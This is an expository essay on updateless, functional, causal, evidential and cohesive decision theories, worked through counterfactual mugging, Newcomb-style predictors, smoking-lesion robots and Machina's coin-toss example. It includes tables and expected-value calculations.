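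No real agent could write out such a table for a complicated world. An agent that makes ten yes-or-no observations in a row may see any of 1,024 sequences. If it can respond to each sequence in two ways, it has 2¹⁰²⁴ policies to compare, a number with 309 digits. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls UDT elegant but says it makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation. For simplicity, Dai presents his algorithm as a brute-force search, and he expects that a practical one would do something cleverer.

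UDT pays in counterfactual mugging with or without the revision, because only one input calls for a decision, so choosing an output for that input is the same as choosing a policy. Meacham's cohesive decision theory, published in 2010, also selects acts by finding a best overall strategy.

### How accurate Omega has to be

To apply McAllister's formula to an imperfect Omega, let p again be the probability that Omega predicts correctly. Each E now describes what happens in both worlds, and U(E) is the average gain across the two.

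| Policy f | Tails world | Heads world | M(f, E) | U(E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | You lose $100 | You get $10,000 | p | $4,950 |
| Pay | You lose $100 | You get nothing | 1 − p | −$50 |
| Refuse | You lose nothing | You get nothing | p | $0 |
| Refuse | You lose nothing | You get $10,000 | 1 − p | $5,000 |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding the results for each policy gives the same expected values as before, 5,000p − 50 for paying and 5,000(1 − p) for refusing. UDT therefore pays when p is greater than 0.505. U(E) already includes the coin's probabilities, so M covers only the uncertainty about what Omega would predict.

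Omega might be better at recognising payers than refusers. Let a be the probability that it predicts payment from a payer, and b the probability that it predicts payment from a refuser. The expected advantage of paying is then 5,000(a − b) − 50 dollars, which is positive when a − b is greater than 0.01. So a UDT agent decides by how much the prediction depends on its policy. If Omega predicted payment from 90% of people regardless of their policies, it would be right about most payers, but a would equal b and UDT would refuse.

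The coin doesn't have to be fair either. With a perfect predictor and a prior probability h of heads, the policy of paying has an expected value of

10,000h − 100(1 − h) = 10,100h − 100,

so UDT pays when h is greater than 1/101, or about 0.99%. If h is 1%, paying is worth just $1 in expectation. If h is 0.5%, paying loses $49.50 in expectation, and a UDT agent keeps its money.

This threshold is close to the 1% at which an EDT agent starts paying the unreliable messenger, but the EDT agent applies its threshold to its credence in heads after the messenger's report, while the UDT agent uses its prior credence. If that prior is above 1/101, the UDT agent pays even if it is now certain of tails. The thresholds differ slightly because the messenger keeps your $100 whichever way the coin landed, whereas Omega takes it only after tails.

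If the coin is biased and Omega is right 90% of the time, an updateless agent pays only if h is greater than 1/81, or about 1.2%. In every version, the answer depends on the prior, so a complete theory has to say which prior the agent should use.

### What an updateless agent does with evidence

Despite the name, an updateless agent still uses what it sees. A policy can assign a different act to each observation, and the best policy usually does. Suppose you see how a fair coin has landed, and someone then offers you an even bet of $10 on the result. Betting on whatever you see wins $10 however the coin lands, while always betting on heads wins $10 if it lands heads and loses $10 if it lands tails. A UDT agent therefore bets on tails when it sees tails.

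Dai's second example in *Towards a New Decision Theory* involves more learning. An urn contains five red balls and five white ones. An AI draws them one at a time without putting any back. Before each draw, it states a probability that the next ball will be red. Its score for the draw is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that came up. Giving that colour a probability of 1 scores 0, and giving it 0.5 scores −1.

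The algorithm looks for the policy with the best average score over every order in which it could draw the balls. That policy is to divide the number of red balls left by the total number left. In Dai's sample run, the first two balls are red and the next two are white, so the predictions for the first five draws are 5/10, 4/9, 3/8, 3/7 and 3/6. A Bayesian who updated after each draw would make the same predictions.

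Using the evidence improves the score. There are 252 equally likely orders of red and white, and this policy always scores a total of log₂(1/252), or about −7.98. An agent that ignored the draws and said 0.5 every time would score −10.

To see why the answers match, suppose that two conditions hold. Your policy does not affect how likely you are to make each observation, and what happens to you after one observation does not depend on what you would have done after another. The expected utility of a policy f is then a sum with a separate term for each observation x:

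EU(f) = Σ P(x) E[U | x, f(x)].

P(x) is the prior probability of observing x, and f(x) is the act that the policy assigns to it. Each act appears in only one term, so you can find the best policy by finding the best act for each observation separately. Updating on x amounts to keeping only the term for x and dividing it by P(x). Since P(x) is the same for every act, dividing by it doesn't change which act is best.

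The urn example meets both conditions. The AI's answer after drawing two red balls affects its score only in runs that start with two red balls. In counterfactual mugging, the second condition fails because your gain after heads depends on f(tails). An agent that updates on tails drops the heads term as if it were the same for both policies, but it is $5,000 higher for the policy of paying.

*Embedded Agency* describes a card game in which the second condition also fails, although nobody announces a prediction. Alice draws a high or low card and wants Bob to think it is low. Bob can't see the card, but he is good at working out what Alice would do. If she draws a low card, it seems best to show it to him. But if she would show every low card, Bob can infer that any card she hides is high, so she can never keep a high card secret. An updateless Alice considers what Bob would infer if she had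 drawn a high card, so she hides her low card too. *Embedded Agency* treats the game as equivalent to counterfactual mugging.

Under these conditions, updating makes no difference to an agent that otherwise reasons in the same way. UDT can still differ from CDT or EDT in such cases. In Newcomb's problem there is nothing to update on, but UDT takes one box and CDT takes two, because the theories differ on what follows from the choice.

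### Functional decision theory and the output that never happens

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) develops a close relative of UDT and lists Dai's post among its predecessors. An agent that follows functional decision theory (FDT) treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent and an accurate predictor to two calculators that are both working out 6288 + 1048. The calculators may have different designs, and neither affects the other, but if both work properly they will both show 7336. In FDT's terms, the behaviour of each calculator "subjunctively depends" on the same function. Your answer to Omega and Omega's prediction are related in the same way. The relation can survive some errors, since 7336 on one calculator is good evidence of what the other shows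 even if a fault occasionally changes a digit.

A CDT agent intervenes on its act, while an FDT agent intervenes on a node in its causal graph that represents the output of its decision function. This changes both its act and Omega's prediction. This step isn't enough to make an agent pay, since TDT does something similar and still refuses. FDT also leaves the observation out of the formula.

The table follows riceissa's classification, with each theory's answer to counterfactual mugging added.

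| Theory | What the agent compares | Updates on tails? | What the agent supposes | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Acts | Yes | An intervention sets its act | Refuse |
| EDT | Acts | Yes | It learns that it performs the act | Refuse |
| TDT | Acts | Yes | Its algorithm gives a certain output | Refuse |
| UDT 1.0 | Acts | No | Its algorithm gives a certain output | Pay |
| UDT 1.1 | Policies | No | Its algorithm implements a certain policy | Pay |
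| FDT (preferred version) | Policies | No | Its algorithm implements a certain policy | Pay |

FDT also has a version that compares acts, and riceissa knows of no problem where its answer differs from UDT 1.0's. The theories differ mainly in how they make the supposition in the fourth column. In the comments on riceissa's post, Dai says he prefers ordinary conditional probabilities. His agent conditions on the statement that its source code gives a certain output, using credences that allow for uncertainty about mathematics. He finds this simpler than intervening on a graph, and he knows of no compelling argument for the graphs. In this respect, UDT is therefore closer to EDT, and FDT is closer to CDT.

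Both approaches run into the same difficulty. What S returns after tails is a mathematical fact. If S returns "pay", the statement "S returns 'refuse'" is false in the same way that 6288 + 1048 = 7337 is false. But to compare paying with refusing, the agent has to consider what would happen if that statement were true. It can't work this out with ordinary logic, because every statement follows from a contradiction. "If S refused, Omega would give me a million dollars" and "If S refused, Omega would give me nothing" would both be true.

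Soares and Fallenstein treat choosing policies and reasoning about such logical "counterfactuals" as two separate insights behind the newer theories. Only the first is easy to state precisely, and they conclude that there is not yet a satisfactory theory of counterfactual reasoning. Demski agrees that there is no accepted account of what logical counterfactuals are.

Dai's approach avoids the contradiction as long as the agent hasn't worked out what it will do, because it can still give each output some probability and condition on either. But an agent that proved in advance that it would pay would give refusing a probability of zero, so it couldn't condition on refusing. An EDT agent that can predict its own choice has the same problem. According to the wiki entry on UDT, a full statement of the theory also needs a robust account of uncertainty about logic, which researchers have not yet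 properly formalised.

Wolfgang Schwarz makes a similar objection in *On Functional Decision Theory*. An FDT agent has to suppose that its algorithm returns something it cannot return, and Schwarz points out that the theory doesn't specify what probabilities to use under that supposition.

The gap matters little in the standard version of counterfactual mugging, because Omega's prediction is stipulated to match whatever you would do, so we can fill in M(f, E) by hand, as in the table above. But suppose Omega predicts your answer by asking a colleague who learned decision theory from the same book as you and usually agrees with you. UDT would pay if being a payer raised the probability that your colleague says "pay" by more than one percentage point. To calculate that increase, you would need to know how your colleague would have answered if your algorithm had given a different output, and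 neither UDT nor FDT has a general rule for working that out.

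## Causal and evidential theories that choose policies

Versions of CDT and EDT that use the prior to choose policies also pay Omega in the standard case. They need only ordinary causal or evidential reasoning, not the account of logical counterfactuals that UDT and FDT still lack. Comparing CDT, EDT and UDT therefore mixes two independent questions: how to measure what depends on your choice, and whether to evaluate acts using updated credences or policies using the prior.

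### Six theories instead of three

MacDermott and colleagues separate these questions with mechanised causal graphs. These graphs have the usual node for each relevant fact, plus a second node that determines how that fact responds to its causes. Your decision D is what you do when Omega asks. Its second node is your decision rule R, which might be "pay if asked".

Omega's prediction has to depend on R rather than D. If the coin lands heads, you never decide anything, but Omega still predicts what you would have done after tails, and only your rule determines that. R can therefore affect your money through your act if the coin lands tails and through Omega's prediction if it lands heads.

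MacDermott and colleagues call a theory updateful if it compares decisions given everything the agent has observed, and updateless if it compares decision rules without conditioning on any observations. Updateless EDT picks the rule r with the highest value of

E[U | R = r],

and updateless CDT picks the rule with the highest value of

E[U | do(R = r)].

Comparing rules instead of acts isn't enough to justify paying. If you compare "pay if asked" with "refuse if asked" while taking it as given that the coin landed tails, the prediction can't bring you any money, and paying still loses $100. MacDermott and colleagues find it difficult to construct a reasonable problem in which comparing rules in this way gives a different answer from comparing acts.

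On their account, FDT is updateless and intervenes on R in a graph whose arrows represent logical consequences as well as physical effects. An updateful version of FDT is also possible, and TDT resembles it, which brings the total to six theories. The answers for counterfactual mugging in the table below follow from the formulas, assuming that your rule was in place before Omega made its prediction. The last column is for a Prisoner's Dilemma against a twin who runs the same source code as you.

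| Theory | Dependence | Updates? | Counterfactual mugging | Dilemma with a twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Evidential | Yes | Refuse | Cooperate |
| CDT | Causal | Yes | Refuse | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | Logical | Yes | Refuse | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | Evidential | No | Pay | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | Causal | No | Pay | Defect |
| FDT | Logical | No | Pay | Cooperate |

A theory's answer to Omega depends on whether it updates. Updating makes no difference in the prisoner's dilemma against your twin, because you have observed nothing to update on. The answer there depends on how you measure the dependence between your rule and your twin's. Both rules come from the same source code, but physically changing yours would not change your twin's, so even updateless CDT defects. An FDT agent supposes that the code produces a different rule for both of you, so it cooperates.

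The three updateless theories also need different kinds of data. To apply updateless CDT, you could take 1,000 people and give each of them a rule at random before Omega examines them. Of the 500 given the rule of paying, about 250 would see heads and get $10,000, and about 250 would see tails and lose $100, for an average gain of $4,950. For updateless EDT, you could watch people who already have one rule or the other and average their results over both outcomes of the toss. FDT depends on what would happen if an algorithm gave a different output everywhere, and MacDermott and colleagues point out that nobody can say, even in principle, how to find this out by experiment. They think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, since the two seem to disagree only on problems that philosophers suspect are badly defined.

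### Cohesive expected utility

Meacham had already described a causal and an evidential theory of this kind in 2010, as part of an argument about agents who cannot bind themselves. His cohesive decision theory gives each comprehensive strategy a score:

CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(wᵢ : CS) · iu(wᵢ).

The sum is over the possible worlds wᵢ, which are complete ways things might be. CS is the proposition that you will act according to a particular comprehensive strategy. The function ic gives your initial credences, and iu(wᵢ) is the utility you initially assigned to wᵢ. You find the strategy with the highest score, then perform the act it assigns to the decision problem you now face.

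The colon stands for one of two operations. In the evidential version, ic(wᵢ : CS) is the ordinary conditional credence ic(wᵢ | CS). You discard the worlds where CS is false and scale up the probabilities of the others. In the causal version, you use "imaging". You take the probability of each world where CS is false and move it to the world that would have been actual if CS had been true. Imaging doesn't change the probability of any fact that your strategy doesn't influence.

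Suppose that Omega in counterfactual mugging is a perfect predictor, and that your initial credences are 0.5 each for heads and tails and q for being a payer. To score paying, the evidential version discards the worlds where you are a refuser. Half of the remaining probability goes to heads, where you get $10,000, and half to tails, where you lose $100. Paying therefore scores 4,950 and refusing scores 0, regardless of when Omega made its prediction.

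For the causal version, it matters when Omega made its prediction. The table shows what each world contributes when you image on being a payer. "Early" means that Omega made its prediction before your strategy could affect it, perhaps before you were born. "Late" means that your strategy influenced the prediction.

| World you start from | Initial credence | Gain if you were a payer, early prediction | Gain if you were a payer, late prediction |
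|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, and you are a payer | 0.5q | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Tails, and you are a payer | 0.5q | −$100 | −$100 |
| Heads, and you are a refuser | 0.5(1 − q) | $0 | $10,000 |
| Tails, and you are a refuser | 0.5(1 − q) | −$100 | −$100 |

Only the third row differs. In that world, Omega has predicted that you would refuse. If it made the prediction early, the prediction stays fixed when we suppose that you were someone who pays, so Omega is wrong and you get nothing. If it made the prediction late, the prediction changes along with your strategy.

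With a late prediction, paying therefore scores 4,950 and refusing scores 0. With an early prediction, paying scores 5,000q − 50 and refusing scores 5,000q, because Omega has already decided to reward you in a proportion q of the heads worlds, whichever policy you choose. Refusing is then better by $50 for every value of q.

CDT and EDT refuse in both cases because, after tails, the prediction can't affect your money, no matter when Omega made it. A UDT agent pays in both cases, provided that Omega worked out what the agent's algorithm would return. In Wei Dai's theory, Omega's result is a logical consequence of what the algorithm returns, even if Omega worked it out a century earlier.

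| Theory | Late prediction | Early prediction |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | Refuse | Refuse |
| EDT | Refuse | Refuse |
| Causal cohesive theory | Pay | Refuse |
| Evidential cohesive theory | Pay | Pay |
| UDT | Pay | Pay |

The last two rows agree partly because of how Omega makes its prediction. Suppose Omega looked at your parents' genes instead, and predicted payment if they carried a variant common among the parents of payers. Being a payer would still be evidence that Omega had predicted payment, so an agent following evidential cohesive theory would pay if the evidence was strong enough. A UDT agent might refuse, because a different output from its algorithm would not have given its parents different genes.

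### When a policy begins

Causal cohesive theory depends on which events your strategy can influence, but Meacham's formula doesn't specify them. CS means only that you will act in a certain way. If Omega examined you last week and you are deciding tonight, you could regard the strategy as beginning tonight, too late to affect Omega, or as already in your head last week.

Barnett offers an answer as part of his own theory, policy-based causal decision theory. It adds a node called POLICY to the causal graph, with an arrow to the agent's act. The expected utility of an act a is

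EU(a) = Σ Cr(o | do(POLICY = π)) U(o),

where π is the proposition that you are the kind of agent that performs a in this decision problem. The formula is the same as the one he uses for CDT, except that the intervention is on the policy instead of the act.

According to Barnett, POLICY stands for the earliest physical thing that faithfully implements the agent's decision procedure. For an artificial agent, this is its original source code, even if someone first wrote it on a napkin. For a person, it is some collection of neurons. He requires implementation because, in a deterministic universe, the universe's initial state would also fix what you do tonight. That state doesn't implement your decision procedure, so choosing a policy gives you no control over it.

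He uses two stories to show how much depends on the details. In the first, a professor writes a complete decision algorithm on a whiteboard, and two students each build an agent that runs it. The writing is the algorithm's earliest implementation, so POLICY represents the writing, which causes both agents' behaviour. In the second, the professor writes only "Design an agent employing your favourite decision theory", and the students happen to choose the same algorithm. Each agent's policy then begins with its own designer and has no effect on the other agent. Because the agents run identical algorithms in both stories, an FDT agent would cooperate with its twin in either. Barnett's agent has a causal reason to cooperate only in the first.

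This also leads Barnett to disagree with Soares and Fallenstein about the researcher who obtains an agent's original source code and may then blackmail it. They hold that an agent that reasons causally cannot affect what the researcher concludes from code he already has. Barnett replies that the agent's policy is located in the original code, so the policy causally influences the researcher. Barnett's agent would therefore rewrite itself to refuse the blackmail.

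Placing the policy early in the graph isn't enough to make an agent pay Omega. In Barnett's version of counterfactual mugging, Omega asks for $5 and the prize is $1,000,000. He notes that his formula gives two answers. Paying loses $5 if the coin node is fixed at tails, which is what the agent saw, but has an expected value of $499,997.50 if the coin can land either way. Barnett lets the coin vary, and adopts a general rule that the agent should not condition on what it has observed about events between the start of its policy and its act. He admits he has no compelling argument for this in counterfactual mugging itself, and defends the rule with a different case.

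The rule also seems to make the timing of the coin toss matter. If Omega tossed the coin before anyone had written the agent's code, the toss doesn't fall between the policy and the act. The rule then allows the agent to treat tails as a known fact, in which case it would refuse to pay. In Meacham's theory, only the initial credences matter, not when the coin was tossed.

Choosing a policy might also seem to require pretending that you have always acted well. Barnett considers an example whose set-up he credits to the philosopher Hilary Greaves. A gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to you. Last year you could have preregistered for a $100 discount, but you can't remember whether you did. The best plan was to preregister and then join, for a gain of $50. If you didn't preregister, joining now would lose you $50. If p is your credence that you preregistered, joining has an expected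 value of 100p − 50 dollars, so you should join only if p is at least 0.5.

Barnett's agent gets this right because the policies it compares cover only its current decision, and p is the same for both. If it compared plans that also specified last year's act, it would join regardless of what it remembered. He argues that comparing such plans would contradict the problem's description, since an agent who controlled last year's act by choosing a plan couldn't be uncertain about that act.

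### Choosing a policy while still updating

A policy can also be a plan for the future, made by an agent that accepts everything it has observed so far. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) study how CDT and EDT, which philosophers usually apply to single decisions, should work when such an agent makes a sequence of decisions. The agent alternates between acting and observing until a fixed final step, and a hidden state of the world may influence both its actions and its observations.

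They find two natural answers for EDT. An "action-evidential" agent predicts its next observation by conditioning on its past and the action it is about to take. A "policy-evidential" agent also conditions on everything it plans to do later, including what it would do in situations that may never arise.

In their example, a parasite makes people ill and fond of cats. Petting a kitten is pleasant and doesn't cause infection, but infected people do it more often. The agent may later meet a kitten, but it can first pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it.

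Both evidential agents would avoid petting the kitten, since petting it would be evidence of infection. The policy-evidential agent concludes from this policy, before it meets a kitten, that it probably isn't infected, so it decides that the doctor isn't worth the fee. The action-evidential agent draws no such conclusion until a kitten appears, so it sees the doctor.

CDT has only one natural extension. Everitt and colleagues prove that intervening on the whole future policy gives the same probabilities for the next observation as intervening on the next action alone. This is because the agent learns nothing about the hidden state from an intervention, and later actions cannot cause earlier observations. The causal agent sees the doctor and pets the kitten.

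All three agents would refuse to pay Omega. Each conditions on its history, which includes the coin landing tails, and adds up utilities only over what may still happen. Even the policy-evidential agent refuses, because although it considers its whole future policy, it doesn't receive the $10,000 in any of the possibilities that remain.

That agent also could not decide, before the toss, to pay. Everitt and colleagues require a policy to be time consistent, meaning that the action it prescribes after each history must be the best one at that point. They use this requirement to answer the worry that a policy-evidential agent could make rain less likely by planning to do something very improbable if it rained. Once it was raining, the improbable action would usually not be best, so the theory doesn't prescribe the plan. The requirement also rules out a plan to pay Omega after tails, because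 paying is not the agent's best action once the coin has landed tails.

### The smoking robots

The kitten problem is a modern version of the smoking lesion problem, in which a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. CDT recommends smoking if you enjoy it. EDT seems to recommend abstaining, because smoking would be evidence that you have the lesion. Barnett says he prefers a causal theory of policies to an evidential one because being the kind of person who smokes is evidence of having the lesion but doesn't cause it.

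Demski thinks the usual version of the problem is badly posed. It assumes that people with the lesion smoke more, but if they all followed EDT and understood the problem, they would be disinclined to smoke, and the correlation would disappear. In *Smoking Lesion Steelman* he tries to build a stronger version (a "steelman" is the best form of an argument one can find).

A factory has made equal numbers of two types of robot. Smoke-lovers gain 10 units of utility from smoking, and the others lose 1 because of the expense. Every robot loses 100 if it is destroyed. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys every smoke-lover, whether or not it smokes. The robots know all this, but they don't know which type they are. Each robot's decision module uses its utility function to evaluate actions, but the module that holds its beliefs can only infer that function from what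 the robot does.

A smoke-lover that follows CDT reasons that smoking cannot change the hunter's list. It thinks it has an even chance of being on the list, so

EU(smoke) = 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × 10 = −40

EU(don't smoke) = 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 0 = −50.

It therefore smokes, and since smoking has no effect on whether it dies, it gains 10.

For a smoke-lover that follows EDT, smoking is evidence of its type. Let s be its credence that it is a smoke-lover if it smokes, and t the same credence if it doesn't. Then

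EU(smoke) = 10 − 100s

EU(don't smoke) = −100t.

It smokes only if s exceeds t by less than 0.1. Both values depend on how the other robots behave. Demski assumes that every robot occasionally acts at random. If both types smoked only on those occasions, smoking would not be evidence of a robot's type, so smoke-lovers would start to smoke deliberately. If they did this often, nearly every smoking robot would be a smoke-lover, and they would stop again. The population settles where the two options are equally good, with s at about 0.6 and t at about 0.5. Smoke-lovers then smoke about one and a half times as often as the others, so if the others smoke 1% of the time, smoke-lovers smoke about 1.5% and nearly always give up the 10 units for nothing.

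An evidential agent does no better by choosing a policy. Demski defines updateless EDT as an EDT agent that is asked to choose a policy as soon as it comes into existence. The robots' mistake doesn't come from anything they have observed, so knowing less wouldn't help them avoid it. The policy of smoking is as much evidence of being a smoke-lover as the act is. A causal agent that chooses a policy smokes, for the same reason a CDT agent does. Declining to update therefore doesn't resolve the dispute between causal and evidential theories.

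One commenter suggested giving the robots a policy that consults their real utility function and then reasons causally. According to a reply, robots that dislike smoking would find this risky, because they couldn't rule out that they are smoke-lovers and would end up smoking. They would rather write down a dislike of smoking explicitly. A robot's choice of policy would then reveal its type, and the original problem would return.

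Another commenter changed the payoffs so that CDT seems to go wrong. The robots now don't mind being destroyed. Smoking gives a smoke-lover 10, but later makes it ill, which loses it 100 unless the hunter destroys it first. Not smoking gives 0. The hunter will in fact destroy every smoke-lover, so each would gain 10 by smoking. A CDT smoke-lover gives itself only an even chance of being destroyed, so it calculates 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40 and abstains. An EDT smoke-lover reasons that only smoke-lovers ever have a reason to smoke, so if it smokes, it must be one, and the hunter will destroy it before it gets ill. It therefore expects to gain 10 by smoking.

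A defender of CDT replied with a different story that has the same payoffs. A magic sword helps good people do heroic deeds and gives evil people a lifelong itch. If half of all people are evil and you can't tell which you are, it seems sensible to leave the sword alone. A good person who felt pleased at the thought of wielding it would have evidence of being good, but the robots can't notice their own reactions in this way.

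The commenter who changed the payoffs blamed both results on an inconsistency in the robots' calculations. A smoke-lover uses a smoke-lover's utilities even when it considers the possibility that it is the other type. If robots of both types used each type's utilities when considering the possibility of being that type, they would all do the same calculation, and their choice would no longer be evidence of their type.

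Demski accepts that the robots are badly designed, though he thinks people may be similarly ignorant of some of their own values. How far the example generalises depends on how common such ignorance is. *Mixed-Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT* argues that an agent with enough knowledge of itself gets the same answers from CDT and EDT, because it no longer learns anything from its decision about what caused that decision. Such an agent would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, even if it followed EDT.

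## In what sense the agent's past is fixed

People who refuse to pay Omega often say that the coin has already landed and nobody can change the past. This could mean that nothing you do now can cause the coin to have landed heads, that you know it landed tails, or that what would have happened after heads should not affect your decision. The first two claims are true in counterfactual mugging, but neither entails the third.

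### Causation, knowledge and weight

CDT, EDT and UDT agents all accept that paying cannot cause the coin to have landed heads. Wei Dai's broader notion of logical consequence doesn't make the coin depend on your answer either, because the coin is an input to his program for the game.

*Can you control the past?* argues that you can "control" events you have no causal interaction with, including past ones. Its main example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between software twins that receive exactly the same inputs. Someone who accepts this might say that you control what Omega predicted last week. But you don't control the coin even in this broader sense, because how it lands doesn't depend on a copy of you or a prediction of what you will do.

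The three kinds of agent also agree about what they know. Even a UDT agent bets on tails once it has seen tails. It disagrees with the other two only about whether the heads branch should still count when it decides whether to pay.

Giving weight to the heads branch is different from acting as if the coin might still land heads. Gallow, in *Decision and foreknowledge*, describes a bet that costs $50 and pays out $150 if a fair coin lands heads. Before you decide, an oracle who can see the future tells you that the coin will land tails. At even odds, the bet would be worth

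0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × (−$50) = $25,

but you know that you would lose $50, so you should refuse. Gallow uses the case to criticise versions of CDT that rely on the objective chance of heads, which he thinks is still 50% after the oracle has spoken. He argues that you should hold fixed everything causally independent of your choice, including how the coin will land.

A UDT agent also refuses this bet. Suppose the oracle would have announced heads if the coin were going to land heads. Always betting is worth $25 on average, but betting only when the oracle announces heads is worth $50, because it avoids the loss. The best policy is therefore to refuse after hearing "tails". Unlike in counterfactual mugging, what the agent does after one result doesn't affect what it wins after the other.

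### What each agent holds constant

To compare two options, an agent has to decide which facts to hold constant across both. A CDT agent holds constant everything that its act does not cause, whether or not it knows what those facts are. An EDT agent holds constant the facts its evidence has established, and lets the probabilities of other facts vary if its act is evidence about them. A UDT agent holds constant only what no policy would change, such as the rules of the game and the odds of the coin.

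| Fact in counterfactual mugging | CDT agent | EDT agent | UDT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the coin landed | Constant: tails | Constant: tails | The same odds for every policy: 0.5 each |
| What Omega predicted | Constant, though unknown | Varies with the act | Varies with the policy |
| What you would get after heads | Left out | Left out | Varies with the policy |

The coin's odds are the same whether an agent pays or refuses, so in this sense a UDT agent also treats the coin as fixed. But it compares the policies of paying and refusing over both possible results, and Omega responds differently to the two policies if the coin lands heads.

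Another of Gallow's examples shows how the CDT and EDT agents differ when a past event is unknown. You may take one of two boxes, Lefty or Righty. Yesterday a predictor put $100 in each box if it predicted you would take Lefty, and $10 in each if it predicted Righty. You are certain the prediction is accurate.

A CDT agent is indifferent, because whatever the boxes contain, it would get the same amount from either. An EDT agent expects $100 if it takes Lefty and $10 if it takes Righty, so it would pay up to $90 to take Lefty instead of Righty. Gallow thinks this confuses control over what you believe about the boxes with control over what is in them. He imagines that you look inside the boxes and then watch a friend choose. If you saw $100 in each box, you would think a friend who paid $90 to take Lefty was wasting money.

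An EDT agent that had looked inside the boxes itself would also be indifferent, because it would know what they contained. An EDT agent therefore starts to hold facts about the past constant when it learns them, while a CDT agent holds them constant even before it learns them. The two agree about Omega's coin because they know how it landed and can't influence it.

### Two ways to understand the weight on heads

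UDT gives the heads branch a weight of 0.5, but this can't be the agent's current credence in heads, because the agent is certain that the coin landed tails. The weight has two main interpretations.

On one interpretation, the probability measures how much the agent cares. A UDT agent cares about every possible world in proportion to how probable that world seemed when its builders wrote its code, and learning which world is actual doesn't make it care more about that one. Someone who accepts this might believe that all possible worlds are equally real and that the agent acts in all of them at once. Or they might believe that only one world is actual, but that the agent still cares about what happens in the others. After paying Omega, such an agent could be pleased that it receives $10,000 in a world that does not exist.

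The other reading treats the agent as a deontologist, someone who cares about doing what is right regardless of the consequences. This agent cares only about the actual world, and in that world only about whether its act meets a fixed standard, which is the UDT formula, including the probabilities that the builders put into it. Those probabilities are just numbers in the calculation that defines the right act, and no longer represent anything the agent believes or hopes for. The agent can consider what would have happened after heads without thinking that the heads world is real in any sense.

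If the builders were going to receive the agent's earnings, they would have good reason to choose this standard, because they write the code before they know how any coin will land. The agent may have no interest in those earnings.

If the agent works this way, Omega can take its money but can't make it worse off by its own standard. This would be true even if Omega asked for something other than $100, because the agent values only acting rightly, and it always does that by following the formula.

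Both readings fit the same formula and predict the same behaviour, so you could not find out which is correct by watching what a UDT agent does. They do require the agent's utility function to have a particular form, in which it values each world separately and adds up the results:

U(E₁, E₂, ...) = Σ pr(Pᵢ) uᵢ(Eᵢ).

Here Eᵢ is what happens in world Pᵢ, uᵢ(Eᵢ) is how good that is, and pr(Pᵢ) is that world's weight. Dai's theory also allows an agent to have preferences about combinations of events in different worlds, and such an agent might not have a single weight for each world.

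The readings matter more if you are deciding whether to pay Omega yourself. On the first reading, you have a reason to pay only if you care about a merely possible heads world, since the deterministic coin in *Counterfactual Mugging* leaves no real one that you care about. Someone who only wants money in the actual world can reply that they don't care about a merely possible one. On the deontological reading, you don't need to care about other worlds, but you have a reason to pay only if you already accept the standard. The builders chose that standard because they didn't yet know how the coin would land, and you do know.

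### How much concern is plausible

You might care about the unrealised heads world, but less than you care about the actual one. We can't tell from most people's reactions to the original problem whether they care about both worlds equally or care less about the heads world, because the prize is a hundred times the cost.

Suppose instead that Omega asks for $100 after tails and would have given a predicted payer only $101 after heads. Before the toss, paying has an expected value of

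0.5 × $101 − 0.5 × $100 = $0.50,

so a fully updateless agent still pays. It gives up $100 for the sake of a policy that was worth 50 cents.

Let w be how much you care, after seeing tails, about a dollar in the heads world compared with a dollar in the actual world. If the coin is fair and Omega predicts perfectly, you have a reason to pay when w times the prize exceeds $100.

| Concern for the heads world (w) | The prize must be more than |
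|---|---|
| 0 | No prize is large enough |
| 0.01 | $10,000 |
| 0.1 | $1,000 |
| 0.5 | $200 |
| 1 | $100 |

You would pay for a chance at the original $10,000 prize if w were even slightly above 0.01, but for a chance at $101 only if w were above 0.99. Someone who would pay for a chance at $10,000 but not at $101 may therefore care about unrealised worlds, but less than UDT requires. The intuition that you should pay in the standard case is weak evidence for UDT, because a w of 0.02 would also explain it.

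Your concern might also depend on who would benefit. Perhaps the part of your utility function about other people keeps its prior weights, while the part about you changes as you learn which world you are in. After tails, you might still count $10,000 that heads would have brought to a hospital, but stop counting $10,000 that would have gone to you.

However, partial concern can still leave you changing your mind after the toss. If w is 0.5 and the prize is $150, then before the toss you would want to commit to paying, because that has an expected value of $25. After tails, you would value the prize at only $75 and refuse to pay $100 for it. With this w, the same reversal happens for any prize between $100 and $200. Partial concern therefore narrows the range of prizes for which you change your mind, but only a w of 1 eliminates it.

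### Machina on risks already borne

In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-Expected Utility Models of Choice Under Uncertainty* (1989), the economist Mark Machina gave a different reason for taking unrealised branches into account. In his best-known example, a mother has one treat that she can't divide between her children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than give it to either one outright.

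The coin favours Abigail. Benjamin then reminds his mother that she prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat outright, and asks her to toss it again. She refuses, because he has already had his chance. If she ignored the first toss, she would have to agree with him and would face the same argument after every later toss.

If the mother cared only about who got the treat, expected utility theory could not explain her preference for the toss, because the average of two equal utilities is no higher than either of them. Machina was defending people whose preferences depart from expected utility theory in this way. Critics had argued that such people would abandon their own plans halfway through. He replied that this follows only if they make each later choice as if nothing had come before it. A person who has borne a risk can reasonably take it into account, even though the other outcome,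 good or bad, never happened.

Machina's reason comes from the agent's preferences. Abigail's mother prefers giving her the treat after a fair toss to giving it to her without one. A UDT agent doesn't need such preferences. It can value dollars after heads and dollars after tails separately and add them up, and it counts the heads branch only because of Omega's prediction. If Omega tossed the coin but made no prediction, a UDT agent with separable preferences would ignore the heads branch, while Abigail's mother would still refuse to toss again.

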